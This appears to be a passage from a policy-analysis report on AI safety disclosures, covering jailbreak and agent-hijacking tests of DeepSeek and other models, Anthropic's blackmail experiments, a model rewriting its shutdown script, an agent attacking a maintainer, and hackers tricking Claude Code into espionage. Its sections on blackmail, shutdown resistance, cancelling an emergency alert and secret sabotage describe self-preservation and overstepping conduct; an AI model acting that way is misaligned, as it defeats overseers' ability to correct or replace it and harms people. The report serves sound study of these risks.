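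Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed another law. The Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had filed three such reports without mentioning Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. On this view, regulators could have caught the problem earlier by enforcing the existing act. That is plausible, but enforcement has been slow and politically difficult. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue ticks, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The Commission had still not decided the Grok case when the ban took effect.

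In February 2026, weeks after the images spread, the Pentagon reportedly made a deal with xAI to use Grok in classified systems. Warren asked Hegseth to explain the deal, given press reports that a National Security Agency review had found security concerns with Grok that didn't apply to other models.

In October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. On 3 December, the day after the European ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites.

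## Jailbreak tests of DeepSeek and the turn to China

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 as an open-weight model and showed investors a new skill, which neither Gemini nor Grok had done. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming at a much lower price. Press reports put its training cost at about $6 million, but that figure covered only the final training run of R1's underlying model, not the earlier research. Eleven days after the release, security researchers reported that R1's safeguards hardly worked. The two pieces of news came so close together that their effects are easy to confuse.

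### Fifty harmful requests

The researchers came from the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment that also sells security software. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks. Cisco reported that the program jailbroke R1 on all 50 and that the assessment cost less than $50. Cisco ran the same test on five American models.

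| Model | Developer | Weights | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 26% |

R1 and Llama differed by two of the 50 requests, which could easily be chance. The success rate also measures how often a model complied, not whether its answers would have helped a criminal, so it is weak evidence about marginal risk.

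Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. Llama's result weakens that explanation, since Meta had spent far more on training and its model failed almost as often. DeepSeek may instead have put little work into safeguards, as one reader commented under the report. Cisco also had a commercial interest, because the report advised businesses to use third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells. But the finding about R1 was sound. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* noted that several other security firms had found R1 vulnerable to jailbreaks that were already well known.

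### Nvidia's fall and the spending that followed

On Monday 27 January, four days before Cisco published its results, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. The company lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 per cent. Even if Nvidia's shares normally move twice as much as the market, most of the fall is left over:

abnormal return = −17 − (2 × −1.5) = −14 per cent

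Investors feared that if DeepSeek could match o1 with fewer and weaker chips, American companies would need fewer of Nvidia's. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, also links the shock to DeepSeek's claims about cost, energy and chips. The shock is slightly hard to date for an event study because R1 had already been available for a week. Many investors may have noticed it only when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. The Cisco test came after all of these events, and Cisco remarked that the week's coverage had hardly discussed the model's security.

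Nvidia fell again, by nearly 4 per cent, on 31 January, the day the test came out. The same calculation gives an abnormal return of about −3 per cent, which was unremarkable in a week when the shares had risen 9 per cent in one day. The White House also confirmed new tariffs that afternoon.

The fall in Nvidia's shares did not lead to lower spending. Microsoft had already announced about $80 billion for AI data centres on 3 January, and Meta had announced $60 billion to $65 billion on 24 January. In early February Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, up from $52 billion the year before, and Amazon said about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. By October Alphabet expected to spend at least $91 billion and Amazon about $125 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that when a technology gets cheaper, customers use so much more of it that total spending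 goes up. Nadella had made the same argument while Nvidia's shares were falling.

That argument is about price, so jailbreak success rates have no bearing on it. R1 drew attention through its capabilities, without any warning of danger, much as Google's BERT had at Microsoft in 2019. Even R1's performance may have added little to spending, since spending plans were already rising before most investors had heard of DeepSeek.

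R1's weak safeguards didn't deter customers. Microsoft started offering R1 through its cloud service on 29 January, and downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000 per cent over the following months, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Investors were just as unconcerned about Z.ai, a Beijing developer whose safeguards later received mixed assessments. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the company was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July.

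### Whether American models were any better

Readers of the press coverage could easily conclude that DeepSeek was uniquely careless. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, compared R1 only with o1-preview, the best performer, though Futurism's *DeepSeek Failed Every Security Test* noted that Llama had done almost as badly. The CSIS commentary reported attack success rates as block rates. It said that GPT-4o had blocked 86 per cent of the harmful prompts and Gemini 64 per cent, when they had blocked 14 and 36 per cent. This large error was easier to miss because it fitted the story, and the commentary went on to contrast DeepSeek with Western companies that build secure and accountable systems.

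Fine-tuning tests showed less of a gap between DeepSeek and its American competitors. *Illusory Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in February 2025, found that fine-tuning could undo the safety training of a smaller version of DeepSeek's R1 and of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The best evidence in the American companies' favour came on 30 September 2025, when CAISI published its own evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST, which houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to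 follow such instructions as agents running on the American models. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords.

These gaps are far too large to be noise. CAISI and Cisco used different methods, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but some American developers had evidently improved a good deal since GPT-4o. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, adds that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. Many businesses use the models this way, but such tests leave out any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

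The four American models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their results may not represent American models in general. In 2026 Cisco tested 15 closed models from American companies, this time also letting the attacker continue the conversation after a refusal. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), attacks in longer conversations succeeded 88 per cent of the time against one version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 73 per cent against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 25 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* gives 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, Mistral, a French company, had the worst result. The tests show that a few American developers have stronger safeguards than DeepSeek, but the strength of safeguards seems to depend more on the developer than on the country.

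Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called CAISI's report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for CAISI to study Chinese models, including their security flaws and any foreign influence, so the report also covered propaganda. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A reaction quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) combined the security and propaganda findings, calling Chinese models both easier to subvert and more likely to push the party's line. These faults are nearly opposite, since the first is a failure to refuse criminals and the second comes partly from refusing to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre.

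### The reasons behind the bans

Governments began restricting DeepSeek before Cisco published its report. The US Navy warned its staff against using it on 24 January, citing the model's origin among its concerns. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app on 30 January. The next day the governor of Texas banned it from state devices. His order also covered the Chinese social network RedNote and several share-trading apps, to which jailbreak tests don't apply. CSIS attributes the early bans in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea to worries about how the app handled data.

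American federal measures give much the same reasons.

| Measure | What it targets | Reasons its backers gave |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Hawley's bill, January 2025 | AI trade, research and investment with China | Keeping American money and technology from a rival |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, February 2025 | DeepSeek's app on federal devices | Theft of Americans' data |
| No Adversarial AI Act, June 2025 | AI from China and other adversaries in federal agencies | Spying, theft and evasion of chip export controls |
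| Homeland Security order, July 2026 | DeepSeek products in civilian agencies | Servers in China and state access to data |

Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Darin LaHood, a sponsor of the devices bill, said no company tied to the Communist Party should obtain sensitive government or personal data. A Senate bill covers the DeepSeek app and any successor from High-Flyer or a company it owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Because that definition depends entirely on ownership, the bill would remove a DeepSeek app from government devices even if its safeguards were perfect, and would not affect Llama 3.1. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House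 committee on China, welcomed the Homeland Security order and gave the reasons that the table lists for the No Adversarial AI Act. Those reasons did not include jailbreaks. His bill had still not passed.

The Homeland Security order became public only in October 2026. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) quotes the notice's statement that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". Weak safeguards could be one of these, but the news reports highlight concerns about data. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) notes that the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek. Some of those presumably run on American servers and send nothing to China, so data transfer can't justify the whole order.

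Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, makes arguments that would apply to such products. The official argues that a Chinese model running on American hardware still carries the party's positions and that attackers can still hijack it. The official also recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The government therefore had its own unpublished evidence about R1 when the first bans and bills appeared.

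Data collection and rivalry with China prompted these bans, and the bans address those problems, so they are not policy displacement. TikTok had already given Congress a model for removing a Chinese app from government phones, and the bans would almost certainly have come without the jailbreak tests. The tests only gave supporters of restrictions another argument and made poor safeguards look like a Chinese fault, when several American companies had them too. None of the four measures in the table sets a standard that a model's safeguards must meet regardless of who made it. Just Security proposes such a standard, with tests of resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking for both American and foreign models.

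By late 2026 officials were treating Chinese models mainly as competitors. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November has five findings. The first four cover how widely American businesses use Chinese models, why low prices and good performance attract them, how Chinese developers extract abilities from American models, and China's wish to make other countries dependent. The fifth covers risky behaviour and security. The first group of recommendations concerns building an American alternative, which would mean more investment in capabilities. Concern about Chinese AI can therefore intensify the race, but in this report the concern is mainly about how good and cheap the models are.

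### The Chinese response and the tests of 2026

DeepSeek did not answer Fortune's questions about the Cisco test. In September 2025 it published a paper on R1 in *Nature*, rating the model's safety as moderate on its own, about level with GPT-4o's, and higher with the filters used on its hosted service. GPT-4o had itself done poorly in the Cisco test. After the Homeland Security order, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson defended the company by accusing the United States of overstretching the idea of national security.

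Chinese institutions had been testing these models too. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk and only four lower. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says CAICT has anonymised most of its published results, which spares the companies embarrassment but keeps customers from choosing the safer model.

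DeepSeek released its next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that it refused every harmful request made directly, but that 98 to 100 per cent of their attacks succeeded. CAISI's published evaluation (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, but reported nothing on jailbreaks.

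Other Chinese developers had made more progress. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests even under a jailbreak. But it never refused to build working exploits when no criminal purpose was stated, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released the same month, also attempted offensive hacking, and its safeguards did not stop it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. That ability makes its weak safeguards matter more, although the network had no active defenders and the best American models did considerably better with their own outer safeguards switched off.

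In the autumn of 2026, safety testers in China turned to the risk of loss of control. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek then paid for an outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without DeepSeek's filters and 12 per cent with them, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters.

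About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights. Before approving a weight release, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest one already available for download and with leading closed models. This test of marginal risk closely resembles the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss, and its baseline will keep rising in the same way.

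## Anthropic's blackmail tests and cyberattack report, 2025

Anthropic published tests of its model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the day the model went on sale. The tests appeared in the model's system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks. Eighteen months later, DeepSeek paid outsiders to run similar tests of whether its own model would resist being shut down.

In one test, Anthropic told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the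 new system shared its values, and more often when they implied that it didn't.

Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic concluded that the model's misbehaviour was not "a major new risk".

### The same emails for sixteen models

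Four weeks later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to other companies' models. It opens with a demonstration in which an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, operated a computer at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The model was instructed to monitor the company's email and promote American industrial competitiveness. Emails showed that the new board preferred a system with a more global outlook, and that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, would wipe the model at 5 p.m. Another email revealed that Johnson was having an affair. With seven minutes left, the model listed five options, including doing nothing and telling Johnson's wife, and chose to send Johnson a veiled threat.

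For the comparison, the researchers gave 16 models the emails as plain text and ran each 100 times. They ruled out alternatives to blackmail by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. In one version, the model had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. In another, it had no assigned goal, and its replacement had the same priorities.

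| Model | Developer | Blackmail with a conflicting goal | Blackmail without an assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | Anthropic | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Anthropic | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 79% | 25% |
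| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. A direct instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. In a scenario that Anthropic called "extremely contrived", Johnson was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models compared cancelled it in more than half their runs.

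### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025 researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, criticised this line of work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, who may simply have learned that frantic signing brought food and tickles, and funding for the field collapsed.

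Summerfield and colleagues argued that studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, were repeating these mistakes. They thought too many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models in exaggerated human terms. They did not claim that every study had every fault, and the June blackmail study counted its results and included a control. Their objection to its scenario is harder to answer, because a story written to make blackmail the obvious move shows that a model can produce blackmail but is weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

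They also objected to Anthropic's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They argued that a language model can play many parts, and that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly isn't necessarily violent. This is a reasonable argument about the model's character, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account still sends the email.

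Anthropic had already conceded much of the point about realism, acknowledging in its study that the scenarios forced a choice between failure and harm, and that putting the affair right next to the shutdown may have encouraged the model to use it. It had seen no such behaviour in real use, but it also reported an experiment suggesting that artificial tests might understate the problem. In 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test or a real situation before acting. The model resorted to blackmail 55 per cent of the time when it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it said it was in a test. However, it said it was in a test about three times as often as it said the situation was real, which is also evidence that the scenario was contrived.

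David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, made a cruder version of the criticism in April 2026. In Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get their headline, and the model was following instructions. Anthropic did say it had repeatedly revised the prompts to make misbehaviour more likely. But nobody instructed the models to blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 still did so in 37 per cent of runs when told not to. Judging by the table, Sacks's explanation fits some models better than others. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when it had no assigned goal, while Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate hardly changed.

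Sacks also said that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test, but something close to it had already happened. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI agent that offered code to a volunteer-run software project. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to accept it.

Anthropic published its fullest explanation in May 2026. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the model probably treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in fiction. This partly supported the critics, since Summerfield and colleagues had suspected that the model was playing a part. But the test also revealed a real gap in the model's training. Nearly all of its safety training had been ordinary chat, without tools such as email, so it had learned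 little about how to behave as an agent. Training it on examples of resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic said that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had passed the blackmail test.

### Whose model the headlines named

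In May 2025 the coverage was about Claude. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), is typical, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* added the blackmail rate of 84 per cent. Neither could have reported rates for Google's or OpenAI's models, because Anthropic had not yet tested them and their developers had published nothing comparable.

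Those companies had recently disclosed less about their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. Fortune (2025) mentioned the criticism both companies had received for late or missing reports, but its story was about Claude. In Anthropic's later test, Gemini 2.5 Pro blackmailed in 95 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. So for four weeks, companies that had published less escaped blame for behaviour that their models shared.

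*Claude 4 You*, by thezvi, quotes David Manheim, who had anticipated this with an analogy. If only one carmaker published how many people its cars killed, it would look extremely unsafe, but it would also have the clearest incentive to improve.

The June study changed the headlines. VentureBeat's headline referred to leading AI models in general, and its article said that blackmail "wasn't unique to Claude". Anthropic had corrected the impression that it was by testing its rivals, though it also had an interest in finding that they were no better. The association with Claude persisted, and a heise headline in May 2026 was again about why Claude had blackmailed people. These examples show how the story developed, but not how most coverage treated it.

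Readers can't tell from the table which company's models were most prone to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 has the highest rate in the version without an assigned goal, but Anthropic had tuned the prompts on two Claude models, which may have raised those models' rates relative to others. Lynch and colleagues give the same warning about their 2026 results. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did. However, the researchers had developed that scenario partly by testing it on Gemini.

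The disclosures did no visible harm to Anthropic's standing among specialists. The Future of Life Institute gave the company a C in its December 2024 safety index and a C+ in July 2025, the best grade of any company both times. The index gives companies credit for publishing safety information, so Anthropic's grades partly reflect how much it discloses. The index doesn't measure the wider public's opinion.

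### A hacking campaign run through Claude

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described how hackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in real attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

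The hackers chose the targets and tricked Claude into believing it was doing legitimate security work. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

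The cyberattack showed a skill that many organisations pay for, unlike blackmail. In its report, Anthropic asked why anyone should keep releasing models that hackers can use this way, and answered that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. Alongside its warning, it advised security teams to try AI.

Security specialists complained that they couldn't check any of Anthropic's cyberattack report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The report left out technical traces, such as web addresses and file signatures, which intrusion reports normally include so that other organisations can find out whether the same hackers have attacked them. The security firm Volexity had published such traces a month earlier in a report on suspected Chinese hackers who used language models. Anthropic may have given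 details privately to victims and the authorities, but outsiders had to rely on its account of how much Claude had done. Anthropic had also overstated Claude's speed, and the day after publication it corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation. LeCun, who had joked about OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, told Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*). He accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open models. LeCun still worked for Meta, which published such models, but was reportedly about to leave (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack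 fears for regulatory capture*).

The report is an odd one to cite as a case against open models, because the hackers got past the safeguards of a closed one. Anthropic could ban their accounts, though, which a developer can't do to people who run an open model themselves. The United States did not restrict open weights after the report.

### Congress and the two findings

On 26 November, thirteen days after the espionage report appeared, three Republican chairmen asked Amodei to testify. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025), they repeated Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 per cent and its admission about Claude's mistakes. They wrote that the case showed what foreign hackers could do "even when providers maintain strong safeguards", which was generous, because the hackers had defeated Anthropic's safeguards. CyberScoop reported that the committee commended Anthropic for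 disclosing that suspected Chinese spies had used its product.

Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified at a House hearing on 17 December. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) shows that the hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, but members concentrated on the Anthropic report. Andy Ogles, one of the chairmen, said, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed", according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

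The blackmail finding entered politics less directly, and largely through Anthropic. On 5 June 2025 Amodei opened an article in the *New York Times* with the story of the blackmailing model. He argued against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and for a national rule requiring developers to publish how they test their models. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. State governors, child safety campaigners and musicians had also opposed it, so the blackmail test can't account for much of such a lopsided vote.

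Some members of Congress did take up loss of control. At the end of September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill, which did not become law, to make developers submit their most advanced models to federal testing, including for loss of control. It is unclear how much the blackmail tests influenced the bill, because Blumenthal had read out Altman's warnings about superhuman AI two years earlier.

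Congress found the hacking easier to deal with than the blackmail because it involved real victims and a foreign adversary, and a committee was already responsible for defending American networks. The blackmail victim was fictional, and no committee was clearly responsible for the issue. The hearing was about the harm Anthropic had reported, so it was not a case of policy displacement.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the charge of regulatory capture

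California and New York both passed laws in 2025 on the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 53 in January, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the year before, and Newsom signed the new bill on 29 September. New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March and passed it on 12 June, before Anthropic published its test of 16 models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Neither the test nor Anthropic's espionage report can have led legislators to introduce these bills, and Newsom signed SB 53 six weeks before the espionage report.

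The blackmail test may have slightly influenced SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, published in June 2025, mentioned growing evidence that models strategically deceive their developers. Wiener then expanded his bill to require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But the group had already recommended more transparency in its March draft, two months before the system card.

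SB 53 covers both kinds of risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. It also lists extortion among the crimes a model might commit. But the harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so blackmailing one executive wouldn't count. Developers also wouldn't have to report a test like Anthropic's as an incident of deception, because the law excludes behaviour that appears only in an evaluation designed to bring it out. This exclusion is sensible because a duty to report such results might discourage companies from looking for them.

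Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. Five weeks later Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) recounts that he was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's head of policy, described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. The best-known attack on the company followed a warning without a demonstration, although Sacks's frustration had been building for months.

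Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied on 21 October that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers.

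The exemption weakens Sacks's charge considerably. SB 53 imposed its heaviest duties on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and exempted most start-ups. Anthropic already published much of what the law required, while some of its large rivals published less. This gave Anthropic a modest advantage over large competitors, which is quite different from shutting out small ones. The claim about a frenzy is weaker still. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many about deepfakes, chatbots and discrimination, subjects that had little to do with Anthropic's warnings.

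The warnings evidently hurt Anthropic's standing at the White House somewhat, even as the House committee praised the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the government had approved Claude for official use. He was still making the same accusation in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes another critic, who blamed Amodei for the public's poor opinion of AI and linked that opinion to opposition to new data centres. If that is right, alarm was making investment harder, which is the reverse of the usual backfire claim.

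### From $61.5 billion to $183 billion

A common claim is that alarming warnings about AI attract investment. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine calls this "business negging", after the dating tactic of attracting people by being rude to them. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram quotes Levine's joke that Altman got OpenAI to a $150 billion valuation by warning that its product would destroy humanity.

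Anthropic's funding in 2025 looks at first like a good example. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* records that investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, when it raised $3.5 billion, and at $183 billion in September, when it raised $13 billion. The blackmail tests came in between. But Anthropic announced with the September round that its run-rate revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion in August. The valuation tripled while revenue grew fivefold:

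- March valuation ÷ January run-rate revenue = 61.5 ÷ 1 ≈ 62
- September valuation ÷ August run-rate revenue = 183 ÷ 5 ≈ 37

The first ratio is somewhat too high because revenue had already grown by March, but it would still be 41 if revenue were $1.5 billion that month. Investors therefore paid no more for each dollar of revenue after the blackmail tests than before, which leaves no unexplained jump to attribute to the alarm. OpenAI's valuation also rose, from $300 billion in March to $500 billion in October, without a comparable scare about its models.

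Much of Anthropic's growth came from programming. Claude Code became generally available on the same day as the system card was published, and by September its annualised revenue exceeded $500 million. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that by mid-2025 the company had 32 per cent of business use of language models, ahead of OpenAI's 25 per cent. The blackmail story clearly didn't frighten these customers away. Some may have valued Anthropic's candour, but a simpler explanation is that they wanted a tool that writes good code.

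The espionage report is a better test of the capability signal. On 18 November, five days after it appeared, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic at a reported valuation of about $350 billion, nearly double the September valuation. But The Information had reported early that month that Anthropic might seek a valuation of $300 billion to $400 billion. The deal also committed Anthropic to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, and the companies could hardly have negotiated that in five days. Investors had therefore been considering roughly this price before the report appeared, and Anthropic's run-rate revenue had by then reached about $7 billion. By May 2026, its run-rate revenue was $47 billion and its valuation was $965 billion.

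## Claude Mythos, share prices and Anthropic's funding, 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the general public. It said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Seven weeks later, Anthropic announced its $965 billion valuation. If alarm attracts investment anywhere, it should do so here, because companies pay well for skill in finding such flaws and the funding round was one of the largest in history.

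News of Claude Mythos had already leaked in late March, when Fortune reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had left exposed through an error in its publishing system. The draft called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026).

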